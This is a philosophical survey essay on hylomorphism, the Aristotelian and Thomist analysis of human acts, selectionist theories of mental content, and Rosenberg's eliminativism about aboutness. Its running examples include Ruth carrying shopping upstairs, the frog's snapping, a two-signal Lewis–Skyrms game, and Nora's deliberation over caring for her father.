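Physicists disagree about what happens in a measurement, so this is a lot to rest on one theory. The theory also may not help in Ruth's case. The heat of a large object affects the particle, and heat is an ordinary physical property that a lump of steel has as much as she does. Nothing in the theory connects the behaviour of her particles with her wish to help. Breidenbach and Sadasivan say they do not expect to persuade reductionists and want only to show that their own view is coherent and explains something.

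Howard Robinson, a long-standing critic of forms, argues in *Middle-sized Objects, Hylomorphism and Transubstantiation* (2025) that their defenders face a dilemma. If an organism's parts would cooperate just as well without a form, the form does not unify the organism. If the parts do need a form in order to cooperate, biologists have good reason to look for it. Robinson is replying partly to Oderberg, who says that no biologist could ever discover a form because forms are not a scientific matter. Robinson thinks Aristotle and Aquinas believed that forms affect how matter moves. On that view, a water molecule should behave differently in an oak tree, an elephant and a laboratory. Robinson calls this "a bold empirical claim" and leaves it to others to test.

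Similar claims have a poor record. Pinheiro da Silva recounts how biologists and philosophers around 1900 argued that chemistry could never explain digestion or heredity, and how some posited special biological forces instead. By the middle of the twentieth century, other scientists had explained digestion and heredity in terms of molecules. A form that pushed Ruth's molecules off the course set by physical laws would be another such force. It is logically possible, but nobody has found one.

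Pinheiro da Silva therefore proposes that forms might make a difference without exerting any force. Physical laws often leave several outcomes open, he says, and the organisation of the whole can select among them. One example is an enzyme that bacteria need to make working copies of a certain molecule. The bacterial enzyme relies on RNA, while a plant enzyme that does the same job is pure protein and works by a different chemical mechanism. When researchers gave bacteria the plant enzyme in place of their own RNA, the bacteria grew normally. He concludes that the cell's need for the job explains why either enzyme persists, and that molecular details alone cannot explain this. Another example is a thin layer of electrons in a strong magnetic field. In one such system, theory allows one lowest-energy state if the layer is a sphere and three if it is doughnut-shaped, although the forces between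 neighbouring electrons are the same.

These examples count against the idea that local forces determine everything, but any full physical description would include the shape of a surface. Natural selection can explain why the bacteria keep whichever enzyme works. Pinheiro da Silva concedes that perhaps none of these features is a form. The examples show that organisation matters, which reductionists have no reason to deny.

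Simpson and Koons (2025), themselves hylomorphists, raise a further difficulty for hylomorphism in *The Entanglement Problem for Psychological Hylomorphism*. The measured properties of "entangled" particles match, however far apart the particles are, in ways that neither particle's own state fixed beforehand. If particles in Ruth's body are entangled with particles elsewhere, some of their powers depend on a whole larger than Ruth, and her form does not fully determine what her parts can do. Among several repairs, Koons suggests that different substances could share a "group form", and Simpson that the cosmos itself might be a whole with a form and perhaps a mind. Either repair makes it harder to say that Ruth's own form is what makes her the agent.

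A non-Aristotelian can appeal to organisation instead of form. Ruth's parts work together so that what she sees, wants and believes governs where her legs go, which is not true of the contents of a bag or a pile of bricks. This doesn't make her one thing in the strict Aristotelian sense, and a team is also organised, though more loosely. But agency may come in degrees, with a large difference between Ruth and a team.

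### What makes it an act of helping

Even if Ruth is an agent with a substantial form, we cannot tell from that what she is doing on the stairs. She might take the same steps with the same bag for exercise, or as an excuse to see inside the neighbour's flat.

Can Laurens Löwe's *Thomas Aquinas on the Metaphysics of the Human Act* begins with a similar puzzle, whether the action of raising one's arm is the arm's going up, the mental act that explains this, or both together. According to Löwe, Aquinas thinks a human act is a composite, with a structure like that of a material object. When Ruth carries the bag, the movement of her arms and legs is the matter, as bronze is the matter of a statue. The form is an act of will that Aquinas calls "use", by which she puts her limbs to work. First Ruth chooses to carry the shopping up, then her reason commands it, then her will makes use of her body,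 and her body moves. Löwe says scholars have mostly missed this side of Aquinas.

He finds matter and form in the choice as well. Its matter is an act of the will, and its form is the act's direction toward one pursuit rather than another. Form and end coincide here, in the sense that what makes it *this* choice is the pursuit chosen.

Reece, in *Aristotle's Four Causes of Action*, reaches a similar conclusion from Aristotle. Most interpreters have read Aristotle as an early causalist who thought that desires bring actions about as efficient causes. Reece objects that Aristotle normally looks for four causes of any natural change, and that actions are natural changes. The matter of Ruth's act is her body. Its efficient cause is Ruth, not her desire. Its end is to have her neighbour's shopping upstairs. Its form is her active desire to help him, meaning the desire at work in what she is doing.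 She may also want a holiday in Spain, but that desire does not determine what kind of act this is. In Reece's own example, helping a neighbour is beneficent if its form is a desire to benefit him and selfish if its form is a desire for a favour in return.

The two accounts largely agree about the form of Ruth's act, which both locate in something like her will, but they disagree about its matter. On Löwe's reading, Aquinas takes the matter to be Ruth's movement. On Reece's reading, Aristotle takes it to be the body that moves, just as the matter of an eclipse is the moon and not its darkening.

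Reece explains how a desire can be a form by comparing it to the art of building. The builder lays the bricks, but his art makes what he is doing with them a case of building. A desire similarly gives the agent a standard for judging how far she has got. On the second landing, Ruth knows that she has one more flight to climb before she has done what she set out to do. Reece does not quite identify the form with the end. The desire is part of the act from the beginning, but the end cannot be part of it, since it lies in the future and may never come about. Still, a desire is the desire it is because of what it is for, so we cannot say what the form of Ruth's act is without naming its end.

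Reece briefly suggests that this solves the problem of Davidson's climber, whose wish to be rid of his companion unnerved him so much that he let go of the rope. Reece says that a movement can match an intention by accident, but an intention cannot accidentally be the *form* of a movement. That is true, but mainly because of what he means by "form". On this account, the climber's wish was not the form of his letting go because it did not structure the movement or serve as a standard for it. Causalists could say this too, and would then have to explain what it takes for a wish to structure a movement. That is close to their old problem of explaining what it takes for a wish to cause a movement "in the right way".

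Much of what Reece says about standards describes control, and control does not obviously require forms. Ruth shifts her grip when the bag slips, goes round a child on the stairs, and stops at the third floor. The climber's fingers made no such adjustments. But a philosopher who replaces the form of an act with control still has to deal with the case of the neurologist who reads a patient's intentions and moves the patient's arm to match. The control has to be the agent's own, so this philosopher also needs an account of who the agent is. If organisation is enough to make Ruth an agent, the control is hers when it runs through the organised system that she is. The patient would not meet this condition, because part of the control lies in the neurologist. Cases such as that of Jane, who moves her paralysed finger with a device in her brain, will be hard to classify on this view, as they are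 on any other.

Anscombe and Davidson offer descriptions as another replacement for forms. Löwe explains that if a man cuts himself while shaving, they regard his shaving and his cutting himself as one event, which is intentional under the description "shaving" but not under "cutting himself". Similarly, Ruth is carrying up the shopping and wearing out the stair carpet, but she acts intentionally only under the first description. An Aristotelian may object that we apply a description from outside, whereas a form is in the act, but the relevant description is the one under which Ruth herself intends what she is doing, and her intention is present as she acts. She can use it to tell whether she has finished, and it is hard to say what a form would add.

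One possible answer is that an act has many true descriptions but only one form, which settles what it really is. Traditional natural lawyers would welcome this, because they think an act's moral kind depends on what it is in itself. But suppose Ruth wants to help her neighbour and also hopes he will feed her cat in August, and both desires keep her climbing. Reece considers a similar case, in which someone decides not to eat cake but eats it anyway, in smaller bites and with some self-reproach. He says the decision and the appetite both belong to the form of the action, because both affect how the person does it. By the same reasoning, Ruth's act is both beneficent and selfish, and someone who spoke only of descriptions would conclude the same.

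## Whether purposes can be reduced to other causes or denied altogether

Reductionists say that Ruth carries the shopping upstairs because she wants to help her neighbour, and that this want is a brain state that makes her legs move. But a want is always a want *for* something, and it is not obvious how a state of a lump of matter could be for or about anything. Until reductionists explain that, they have located Ruth's purpose in her brain without reducing it to other causes. Eliminativists think it can't be explained, because no brain state is about anything.

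### What a heart is for

The best-developed reductionist programme begins with organs. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, and everyone agrees that only the pumping is its function. In the 1970s Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. For organs, the explanation is natural selection. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, who inherited similar hearts, so hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped. The thumping did not help those animals survive, so on Wright's account it is not a function.

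Wright had to amend his definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. A man who grips a live electric pole might be unable to let go because of the current. His grip persists because it lets the current through, but that is not its function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoid such cases by mentioning selection explicitly. On their view, a heart's function is whatever past hearts did that led natural selection to preserve them.

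This definition does not mention anyone's intentions, and it does not require the future to act on the present. It also allows for failure. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because of what ancestral hearts did.

### What the frog is after

The next step is from hearts to brain states. If a brain state were about whatever causes it, nobody could ever make a mistake. Suppose that out of the corner of your eye you take some crumpled paper for a cat. The paper caused your brain state, so it would be among the things the state is about, and you would not be mistaken.

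Fred Dretske suggested that a state is about what it has the *function* of indicating, which leaves room for mistakes, because things sometimes fail to do what they are for. He then raised a difficulty about some seabed bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that pull them down into mud with little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them upward to their deaths. The bacteria seem to have made a mistake about where the safe mud is, but perhaps their magnets only have the function of indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly.

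Philosophers usually illustrate the problem with a frog. A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, and a state of its visual system triggers the tongue. Millikan asks what made this state useful to the systems that rely on it. It fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped, so she thinks it is about frog food. Neander asks how the state is produced. A frog's eyes cannot respond to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured them for detecting it, and she thinks the state is about something small, dark and moving. If a frog snaps at a lead pellet rolled past it, Millikan will say that it misperceived the pellet, whereas Neander will say that it saw the pellet correctly and was unlucky that it was not food.

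Jerry Fodor argued that selection cannot settle what a frog's snapping is aimed at. If the flies in a pond are the only small, dark, moving things there, then snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things help the frog equally. Reductionists reply that selection depends on what *causes* survival, which is why hearts are for pumping and not for thumping. This works for hearts but not for the frog, because responding to small, dark things helped frogs survive by getting them to swallow food, so both the response and the swallowing were causes of survival.

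Each theory also has consequences that are hard to accept. Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind animals called kimu, some of which acquire a mutation that makes them see red and enjoy it. Every morning they climb a hill to look at something red, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state that sends them uphill is about the absence of snorf. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would join a crowd of them to look at a red flag. Neander can say that the kimu simply see red. But her theory covers only perception, and causal theories like hers cannot easily explain thoughts about tomorrow, because tomorrow does not cause anyone to think about it.

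Nicholas Shea counts learning, and whatever helps an organism to persist, as sources of functions alongside natural selection. On his account, a brain state represents a feature of the surroundings if it varies with that feature, or mirrors its structure, and the animal succeeds because of this. His theory suits human beings better than one based on evolution alone, because people learn most of their concepts. However, *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, which proposes another solution, acknowledges that after thirty years reductionists have not satisfactorily answered some of the most important objections to their programme.

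### Why Rosenberg gives up on aboutness

Rosenberg accepts much of this programme. He argues in *The Genealogy of Content or the Future of an Illusion* (2015) that only a process like natural selection could make a brain state be about something, but that no such process ever picks out exactly one thing for it to be about. His example is a man who sees a currawong, an Australian bird that looks like a crow. If the man has never dealt with currawongs before, nothing in his history makes his state the mistaken thought that there is a crow in front of him rather than the correct thought that there is a crow or a currawong.

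Rosenberg rejects the reply that the thought is vague and covers both birds, because "a crow or a currawong" is itself a definite content, and selection does not favour it either. He concludes that the state has no content at all. Fodor thought that arguments like these discredited Darwin's theory. In an interview quoted in Feser's *Mad dogs and eliminativists* (2013), Rosenberg says that they discredit aboutness instead.

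The last step of this argument is doubtful, because a state may be about something even if nothing settles exactly what, just as there are mountains even though nothing settles exactly where they end. All the serious candidates for what the frog's state is about concern the thing in front of its eyes. Rosenberg objects that even rough aboutness requires the possibility of error, and that error requires a definite content to be wrong about. But a frog with a damaged brain will try to catch an experimenter's hand, which is neither food nor small. The frog is wrong on both Millikan's theory and Neander's, so we can say it has made a mistake without deciding between them.

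People, unlike frogs, can also narrow down what they mean. A birdwatcher who learns that the bird was a currawong may say, "Then I was wrong, I thought it was a crow." Rosenberg rules this out by stipulating that the man in his example has no other dealings with currawongs. The reductionist still has to explain how a brain gets from simple states like the frog's to thoughts like the birdwatcher's, and nobody has done this convincingly.

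Rosenberg also appeals to neuroscience. Rats have "place cells" that fire according to where the rat is. Researchers who record these cells can tell the rat's location and predict which path it will take, and Rosenberg says that the order and strength of the firing alone account for its behavior. He finds nothing in the rat resembling a belief, and he expects the same of human brains, which have the same types of neurons. He points out that even Shea sets aside features of human thought such as consciousness and sentence-like structure.

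This may show that rats do not have beliefs, but a thing can be about something without resembling a sentence. A map, for example, is about the place it shows. Rosenberg would say that ink on paper is a map only because people use it as one. A reductionist can reply that the rat uses its place cells to find its way.

### Functions and goals

Other critics reject the reductionists' starting point. Tugby argues that functions depend on goals, so reductionists cannot explain goals in terms of functions.

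He first argues that selection is too narrow a basis for functions. Sea turtles dig holes for their eggs with their flippers, and digging is surely one of the flippers' functions now, even if they did not evolve for it. Robert Cummins's rival theory ignores history and identifies a part's function with what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. This is too broad, because almost everything contributes to something. Heartbeats help make the circulatory system noisy, and mist helps produce rainbows. Cummins handles this by letting the function depend on which capacity a scientist wants to explain, but hearts presumably had the function of pumping before there were any scientists.

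Tugby therefore follows Christopher Boorse, who says that a part performs a function when it contributes to a *goal* of the system. Digging helps turtles reproduce, which is one of their goals, whereas mist serves no goal by producing rainbows. Boorse accepts the odd result that if most people came to wear glasses, holding them up would be a normal function of the human nose.

The turtles are not a strong counterexample to selectionist accounts of function. Many selectionists already look to *recent* selection, because an emu's wings are no longer for flying. If turtles that dig badly leave fewer young, then selection now preserves flippers partly for digging. Tugby can still appeal to uses too new for selection to have affected, but most functions are not like that. A reductionist could also agree that functions depend on goals and then try to reduce the goals. Nagel did this by describing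 goal-directed systems as mechanisms that tend to reach or keep a certain state despite disturbances, as a thermostat keeps a room warm. Tugby's conclusion that goals are irreducible depends on his separate case against reductions like Nagel's.

One of Koons's three objections to Millikan in *Design and Teleology* is that her theory is circular. Animals never produce exact physical copies of themselves, so to say that an animal has reproduced is to say that it has made another of its kind, and Koons thinks that biological kinds are defined by functions. Neander and Rosenberg have answered a similar charge. They propose to trace a line of descent through the mechanisms of inheritance and then mark where selection for a given effect starts and stops, which can be done without knowing the function in advance.

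Koons's second objection supposes that consciousness depends on selected functions. Let Sim be the first animal with the brain structures that produce consciousness. Natural selection had not yet favoured those structures, so they had no function in Sim. On that supposition, Sim was unconscious, although Sim's children, who had the same sort of brain and behaved in much the same way, were conscious.

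His third objection uses a thought experiment by Alexander Pruss. On a planet with exactly our history, aliens carry off every creature at death to a distant paradise, where each has as many descendants as possible. Since all creatures reproduce equally, there is no natural selection, and so on Millikan's theory there are no functions and no thoughts on that planet. Yet nothing on the planet itself differs from Earth. A selectionist can answer that births in the paradise are irrelevant, because the number of descendants that animals left on the planet itself explains which animals live there now.

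Sim is harder to explain away. What a thought is about could reasonably depend on the past. A woman who has met only one of two identical twins thinks about that twin when she remembers their meeting, even if nothing in her brain distinguishes him from his brother. It is much odder for the past to determine whether an animal has a mind at all. Reductionists can avoid part of this problem by applying the theory only to what thoughts are about and not to consciousness, but they still have to say that Sim saw a predator, ran away and had no thought about it.

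### Does eliminativism refute itself?

Reduction faces some difficulty. In *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars*, Veit (2022) thinks that after decades of failed attempts at reduction, philosophers should treat eliminativism as the default. Many philosophers reply that eliminativism is incoherent.

The best-known version of this charge, that eliminativists refute themselves by believing there are no beliefs, is weak. Rosenberg calls such arguments "puerile", and Feser agrees that this one fails, because an eliminativist can stop describing himself as believing things. Similarly, someone who denies that souls exist is not refuted by the reply that his soul is doing the denying.

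The strong version of the objection that eliminativism defeats itself is about truth and error. Veit distinguishes two kinds of eliminativist. Paul and Patricia Churchland deny that there are beliefs and desires, which leaves open whether public language has meaning. Rosenberg denies that *anything* is about anything, including his own sentences. Paul Boghossian argued that all eliminativists must accept Rosenberg's conclusion, because the best arguments against content in the mind are equally good arguments against content in language. He took a sentence's content to be the condition under which it is true. An eliminativist must then say that no sentence has such a condition, but if that claim were true, the sentence stating it would have one. The problem arises even if nobody asserts the claim, whereas a man who says "I am not speaking" makes his claim false by saying it.

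Feser makes a related argument, a kind of objection that Rosenberg thinks is best presented in Lynne Rudder Baker's book *Saving Belief*. Feser uses John Searle's distinction between real and "as-if" aboutness. If we say that a ball *wants* to get to the bottom of the driveway, we are only speaking as if it had a desire. Rosenberg has to treat all aboutness this way. But he also says that people are under an illusion, that they hold false theories and that their brains store information, and Feser thinks these claims require real aboutness. Something with only as-if aboutness, such as a ball that stops halfway down the driveway, can't make an error.

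Rosenberg says that by "information" he means only that one event changes the probability of another, as footprints make it more likely that someone has walked past. Feser (2009), in *Rosenberg responds to his critics*, objects that this is just causation under another name. He compares Rosenberg to a white-collar criminal who would never mug anyone but is willing to embezzle.

### Rosenberg's reply

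In his 2022 paper, Rosenberg takes the strong version seriously and begins by questioning the idea of truth that Boghossian's argument requires. Philosophers have long disagreed about what truth is, and puzzles such as the liar paradox (is "this sentence is false" true?) have gone unsolved for a century. According to "deflationary" theories, calling a sentence true does not attribute any property to it, so saying that "snow is white" is true is only saying that snow is white.

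Boghossian had anticipated this, arguing that anyone who claims that a whole class of meaningful-looking sentences lacks truth conditions must think of truth as a real property, or there would be nothing for the sentences to lack. Rosenberg replies that Boghossian is too confident that such a property exists. But he admits that the deflationary theory does not suit eliminativists either, because they want to say that neuroscience is better than everyday psychology, not merely repeat what neuroscientists say.

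He therefore invents the words "eurt" and "eslaf" ("true" and "false" spelled backwards). Some theories, such as those of physics, predict precisely and keep improving, and some real property must explain their success. He calls this property "eurt". "Eslaf" is the property that explains why other theories predict poorly and never improve. Scientists can look for both properties as they would for any unknown cause, without assuming that theories are about anything.

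Rosenberg is free to name something he has not yet found, but his choice of words makes eliminativism much less startling. "There are no beliefs" now amounts to the claim that everyday psychology predicts imprecisely and has not improved since Homer, which many people who think they have beliefs would accept. He could reply that everyday psychology does badly because there are no beliefs, just as Ptolemy's astronomy did badly because there were no epicycles. But "there are no epicycles" is a claim about what exists in the sky, and he introduced eurt to avoid making claims of that kind.

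He also concedes that everyday psychology is unrivalled at predicting what a few people nearby will do next. By that measure it is rather eurt. He wants to say that it is useful but false, and he says that, as a realist about science, he cannot accept a theory merely because it is useful. He therefore needs to distinguish being useful from being right.

### A game with two signals

To explain how language could work without aboutness, Rosenberg uses a model that David Lewis devised and Brian Skyrms developed. Suppose a lookout sees either a hawk or a snake, equally often, and can chirp or whistle. A second animal sees neither, but it hears the call and either hides in a burrow, which is right for hawks, or climbs a tree, which is right for snakes. Both animals get one point if the act suits the danger and nothing otherwise.

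The lookout and the listener can each follow any of four rules, which makes sixteen pairs. The table gives each pair's average score.

| Lookout's rule | Listener hides at a chirp, climbs at a whistle | Listener climbs at a chirp, hides at a whistle | Listener always hides | Listener always climbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chirps for hawks, whistles for snakes | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Whistles for hawks, chirps for snakes | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
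| Always chirps | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always whistles | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Only two of the sixteen pairs coordinate perfectly, and they use opposite codes. Two others always fail, and the remaining twelve do no better than chance.

Now suppose that animals inherit their rules, take turns in both roles, and leave more offspring the more points they earn. If all the rules are equally common, each earns half a point on average, and selection favours none of them. But chance will soon make some rules more common than others. Say that 30 percent of listeners hide at a chirp and climb at a whistle, 20 percent do the opposite, and the rest ignore the calls. A lookout that chirps for hawks and whistles for snakes now averages 0.55 points, one with the opposite code averages 0.45, and one that always makes the same call averages 0.5. Lookouts of the first kind leave the most offspring. As they become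 more common, listeners that hide at a chirp and climb at a whistle earn more points and spread too. This raises those lookouts' scores further, until nearly every animal uses the same code.

Animals do not have to think about such signalling for it to develop. Rosenberg reports that Skyrms has used proofs and computer simulations to show that it can evolve in creatures as simple as microbes, and that animals can also learn it. But it is not guaranteed to develop. If nine in ten dangers were hawks, listeners that always hid would be right 90 percent of the time, and the population might get stuck with that strategy.

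So signals can be useful without a thinker to give them meaning. It is less clear whether the chirp means anything. A hawk is more likely to be nearby when the chirp sounds, and listeners hide when they hear it, so one could translate it as "hawk", "danger from above" or "hide!" The scores are the same on every translation, so they don't determine which one is correct, and the frog example has the same problem.

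The game also cannot separate truth from usefulness, because its rules reward exactly those acts that suit the danger. If instead an animal loses a few seconds of feeding when it hides needlessly but dies when it ignores a hawk, selection will favour lookouts that chirp at any dark shape overhead. Most chirps may be false alarms, and the system will still work very well.

A follower of Millikan can say that most of those chirps are false alarms. Chirping brought a benefit only when there was a hawk, so the chirp is about hawks. On that reading, the game models how aboutness began and supports the reductionists. Rosenberg has to reject that reading, which means that a chirp without a hawk is just a noise that brought no benefit that time, not a false alarm.

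But Rosenberg wants to say more than this about human language. He says that colour words have been highly adaptive while badly misleading people about their surroundings, and he says much the same about talk of beliefs. The signalling game can explain how such words are adaptive, but to call them misleading, he needs something for them to be wrong about. He hopes that scientists will eventually explain reference and description by their effects on survival, as Skyrms explains signals. Perhaps they will, but the result would be hard to distinguish from a reduction of aboutness.

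### What would follow if eliminativism were incoherent

If the strong argument works, as it seems to against Rosenberg's view in its present form, then some sentences or thoughts are about something. It does not follow that anyone has ever acted for a purpose, since Frederick's eliminativist, who denies purposes but accepts aboutness, does not contradict himself. Nor does it follow that purposes or aboutness are irreducible. In *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, Neander compares three positions on the content of thought: dualism, eliminativism and naturalism, her name for the reductionist programme. Refuting eliminativism does not rule out dualism or naturalism.

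Feser tries to close this gap by arguing that the problem of the frog is insoluble, so a naturalist must either bring final causes back into nature or become an eliminativist. The lack of an agreed solution after thirty years is some evidence that the problem is insoluble, but not much, since other philosophical problems have gone longer without one.

Koons argues separately against eliminating purposes and against reducing them, as a defender of final causes should. He appeals to natural powers instead of selection. A thing is supposed to produce a certain effect in certain circumstances if its nature includes the power to do so. This handles Sim well, since Sim's powers did not depend on any ancestors. It does not obviously help with the frog, which has both the power to snap at small dark things and the power to feed itself by doing so. An Aristotelian will say that the frog snaps in order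 to feed, because a frog's nature aims at feeding. That is plausible, but Millikan says something very similar without mentioning natures. Someone who accepts Koons's account of powers could also do without substantial forms, as Tugby does.

Koons also holds that every power points to its effects, so that an electron's power to repel other electrons is in a real sense "about" their moving apart. But an electron that never meets another electron has not made a mistake. The argument against Rosenberg depended on the fact that people can be mistaken, which powers like the electron's do not explain.

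## How each side explains deliberation

Ruth did not have to think for long before carrying her neighbour's shopping upstairs, but other decisions take weeks. Suppose that Nora's father has Parkinson's disease, lives two hundred miles away from her, and can no longer manage alone. She spends a month wondering whether to give up her job and move in with him, then hands in her notice. Thomists say that she spent the month working out how to reach an end. Rosenberg says that her brain has no ends and that she was never thinking about her father.

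### From a wish to a resignation letter

Aquinas describes a deliberate action as a series of acts in which the intellect and the will take turns. In Nora's case the series runs:

1. She wishes for her father to be well looked after. A wish needs no plan, and people can idly wish for what they know to be impossible, as she may wish that he had never fallen ill.
2. She intends it, which means that she sets out to bring it about by some means or other.
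3. She takes counsel about the means. He could go into a care home, paid carers could visit him, he could move to her flat, or she could move in with him.
4. She judges that moving in with him is best.
5. She chooses to do it.
6. She carries it out. Her reason commands the act, and her will puts her body to work typing a letter of resignation.

Nora need not have noticed six separate stages, and she probably went through some of them several times. Hoffmann and Michon (2017), in *Aquinas on Free Will and Intellectual Determinism*, distinguish deliberation, the whole psychological process that leads to a choice, from the practical inference that explains the choice. Nora's inference leads to her choice from two premises: that her father is to be well looked after, and that moving in with him will achieve this. People often deliberate without being conscious of it, but they or an observer can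 reconstruct the inference afterwards.

A reductionist can accept nearly all of this. On the causal theory, Nora's wish and intention are states of her brain, and taking counsel is a process that these states start and guide and that ends in a movement. The main disagreement is about the step from counsel to choice, where Aquinas thinks Nora's will is free.

### Why no option compels her

Aquinas calls the will a rational appetite, meaning that people can want only what they understand to be good in some way. He thinks Nora could not help wanting something that looked good from every point of view, as happiness does. Moving in with her father is good because he will be safe, but bad because she will lose her salary and see less of her friends. Since she can attend to either side, she is not compelled to want it. A sheep that sees a wolf, by contrast, cannot help running away.

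Even when there is only one means to an end, no one is compelled to take it. Someone who wants to cross the sea has to take a ship, but she can decide not to cross. If moving in were the only way to keep Nora's father safe, she could still decide to accept some risk to him.

Some of Aquinas's early critics, such as Henry of Ghent, thought that he had not made anyone free. Hoffmann and Michon reconstruct the problem as an argument, which for Nora would run:

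1. If Nora reaches the final judgement that she should leave her job, she will choose to leave.
2. Once she has reached that judgement, she cannot make it the case that she never reached it.
3. So she cannot avoid choosing to leave.

Aquinas seems bound to accept the first premise, because he holds that people will things only for reasons and that a choice never goes against the final judgement. The other premise is only that nobody can change the past. So Nora is free only if she could have reached a different final judgement. Scott MacDonald interprets Aquinas as holding that she can judge her own judgements and revise them, but MacDonald does not explain why those further judgements are not determined too. Robert Pasnau reads Aquinas as accepting determinism. On Pasnau's reading, Nora's choice follows inevitably from the whole state of the universe, and she differs from the sheep only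 because she can check her impulses against her long-term beliefs and desires.

Hoffmann and Michon draw on Anscombe to give a different answer, based on the kind of reasoning Nora is doing. Adding a premise can change the conclusion of practical reasoning, though it cannot undo a mathematical proof. Someone who needs a quick way to get from Boston to New York concludes that she should fly. If she adds that she wants to save money, she will conclude that she should drive, although flying is still faster. If she adds that she ought to spend more time with her family, she may conclude that she should stay at home. Nora can likewise add that her salary pays her daughter's university fees, and conclude that she should keep her job.

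There is no fixed limit to the ends Nora might consider, and she may have no scale for comparing her father's safety with her daughter's education. She therefore has reasons for leaving and reasons for staying, but perhaps no reason for leaving *rather than* staying. Hoffmann and Michon contrast her with a doctor who decides against amputating because a less drastic treatment will save the patient. This doctor is pursuing a single end, so she does have a reason for one option rather than the other. An army doctor who wonders whether to stay with her patients or go where the army needs her more is in Nora's position.

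This shows that logic does not force Nora's conclusion on her, but the state of her brain might. A route-planning program can choose the motorway and then drop it after news of an accident. Its conclusions are as open to revision as Nora's, yet the same data always produce the same route. If the state of Nora's brain determined whether and when she would think of the university fees, her conclusion was settled in advance, even though another premise could have overturned it.

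### Unexplained or settled

Besides appealing to logic, Hoffmann and Michon argue that if Nora's reasons do not determine where she stops deliberating, she must have a power to give one set of reasons more weight, or she could deliberate for ever. They concede that what makes her settle on her reasons "cannot be fully explained". Another inference could not explain it, because that inference would itself need explaining. They also deny that she settles by chance, since she does the settling herself.

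Hoffmann had already defended the same view in *Aquinas and Intellectual Determinism*, using Aquinas's account of the fallen angels. The angels make a good test case because they had no ignorance, passions or bad habits to lead them astray. He says all of them acted for reasons, but nobody can fully explain why some acted for an inadequate reason and others for an adequate one.

A critic will say there is a problem whether or not something about Nora explains why she left rather than stayed. If something does, then given that, she was always going to leave. If nothing does, another woman exactly like her up to the last moment might have stayed, and the difference between the two looks like luck.

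Part of this complaint is mistaken, because we can explain why Nora left without explaining why she left rather than stayed. She left so that her father would be safe. If she had stayed, it would have been just as true that she stayed for her daughter's sake. Similarly, physicists explain a radium atom's decay by its instability, but they can't explain why it decayed on Tuesday rather than a century later.

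But the atom decays by chance, and Thomists deny that Nora acts by chance. Hoffmann and Michon say she has a special causal power, which is more than the absence of a determining cause. Her double has the same power, however, so it does not explain why one of them left and the other stayed. Libertarians think that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out. Hoffmann and Michon reply on their behalf that anyone who demands a reason for one option *rather than* the other is denying that people can do otherwise. This reply makes the libertarian position consistent, but it gives little reason to think that Nora can do otherwise.

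Final causes do not depend on how this dispute is resolved. Nora's end, her father's safety, explains what her leaving was for, whether or not she could have stayed, and someone who accepts Pasnau's reading can keep all six stages. However, that end does not explain why she pursued it and not her daughter's education. Reductionists may say that she desired her father's safety more strongly, but unless they can measure a desire's strength independently of what she did, this may mean only that she acted on that desire.

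### The record of beliefs and desires

Many philosophers think free will is compatible with determinism. The Secular Frontier's *I Seem to be Thinking about Alex Rosenberg* (2013) quotes one version of this view, on which freedom is the ability to deliberate about how to achieve our ends. Rosenberg denies that we have even this ability. He says a brain cannot have thoughts about anything, so it cannot make plans or act on them. Whereof One Can Speak's *A Guide to Reality, Part 13* quotes him denying that we ever make plans, even for today or tomorrow. As van Woudenberg (2020) points out in *Self-Defeat, Inconsistency, and the Debunking of Science*, Rosenberg thinks beliefs and desires are as unreal as phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off, and not merely an incomplete explanation of what people do. On Rosenberg's view, Nora's month contained feelings, images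 and silent words, but no wish, counsel or choice in Aquinas's sense.

Rosenberg relies partly on the predictive record of everyday psychology, which explains what people do by pairing a desire with a belief about how to satisfy it. It predicts best for a few people nearby over short periods, and less well for more people, greater distances or longer periods. In thousands of years, he says, nobody has extended its range, made it more precise, found a way to measure beliefs and desires, or systematically identified the conditions under which its predictions fail. He adds that behavioural economists have tried and failed to improve a formal version of it in laboratories.

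Rosenberg (2025) argues in *Solving the explanation paradox* that people keep using explanations by beliefs and desires because evolution wired this kind of explanation into early humans, making it satisfying far beyond the range in which it works.

Within that range they work very well. If Nora tells her firm on the first of May that she will leave at the end of the month, the firm can safely advertise her post. The range has probably grown, too. Pollsters can often forecast how millions of people will vote, to within a few percentage points, by asking a thousand or so strangers how they intend to vote. Rosenberg could say that pollsters merely correlate noises with later behaviour, but they choose their questions by what the words mean.

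A poor predictive record also does not prove that the things a theory mentions are unreal. Seismologists cannot predict when an earthquake will happen, yet nobody doubts that faults exist. Rosenberg, following Churchland, prefers the comparison with Ptolemy's epicycles. But astronomers learned that there were no epicycles only when they had a better theory. Rosenberg thinks neuroscientists now have the beginnings of a better theory of behaviour.

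### Predicting which way a rat will go

The research he relies on goes back to a patient known as HM, who could no longer form many kinds of new conscious memory after an operation removed his hippocampus. Later work on rats, people and other primates identified cells that carry information about an animal's surroundings. Grid cells and other neurons in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, respond to the layout of a space and to the animal's speed and direction. Place cells in the hippocampus combine this information. John O'Keefe, May-Britt Moser and Edvard Moser shared the 2014 Nobel Prize for these discoveries.

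Rosenberg says the prefrontal cortex stores the place cells' firing sequences long-term, compressed about a hundredfold and sometimes in reverse. When these sequences return to the hippocampus, they combine with activity in the nucleus accumbens, which stores the results of past rewards and punishments. The combined activity determines what the rat does. According to Rosenberg, researchers can therefore predict which of several paths the rat will take without any knowledge of its previous experience.

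He infers from these findings that rats have no beliefs, and that people have none either if they store information about their surroundings the way rats do.

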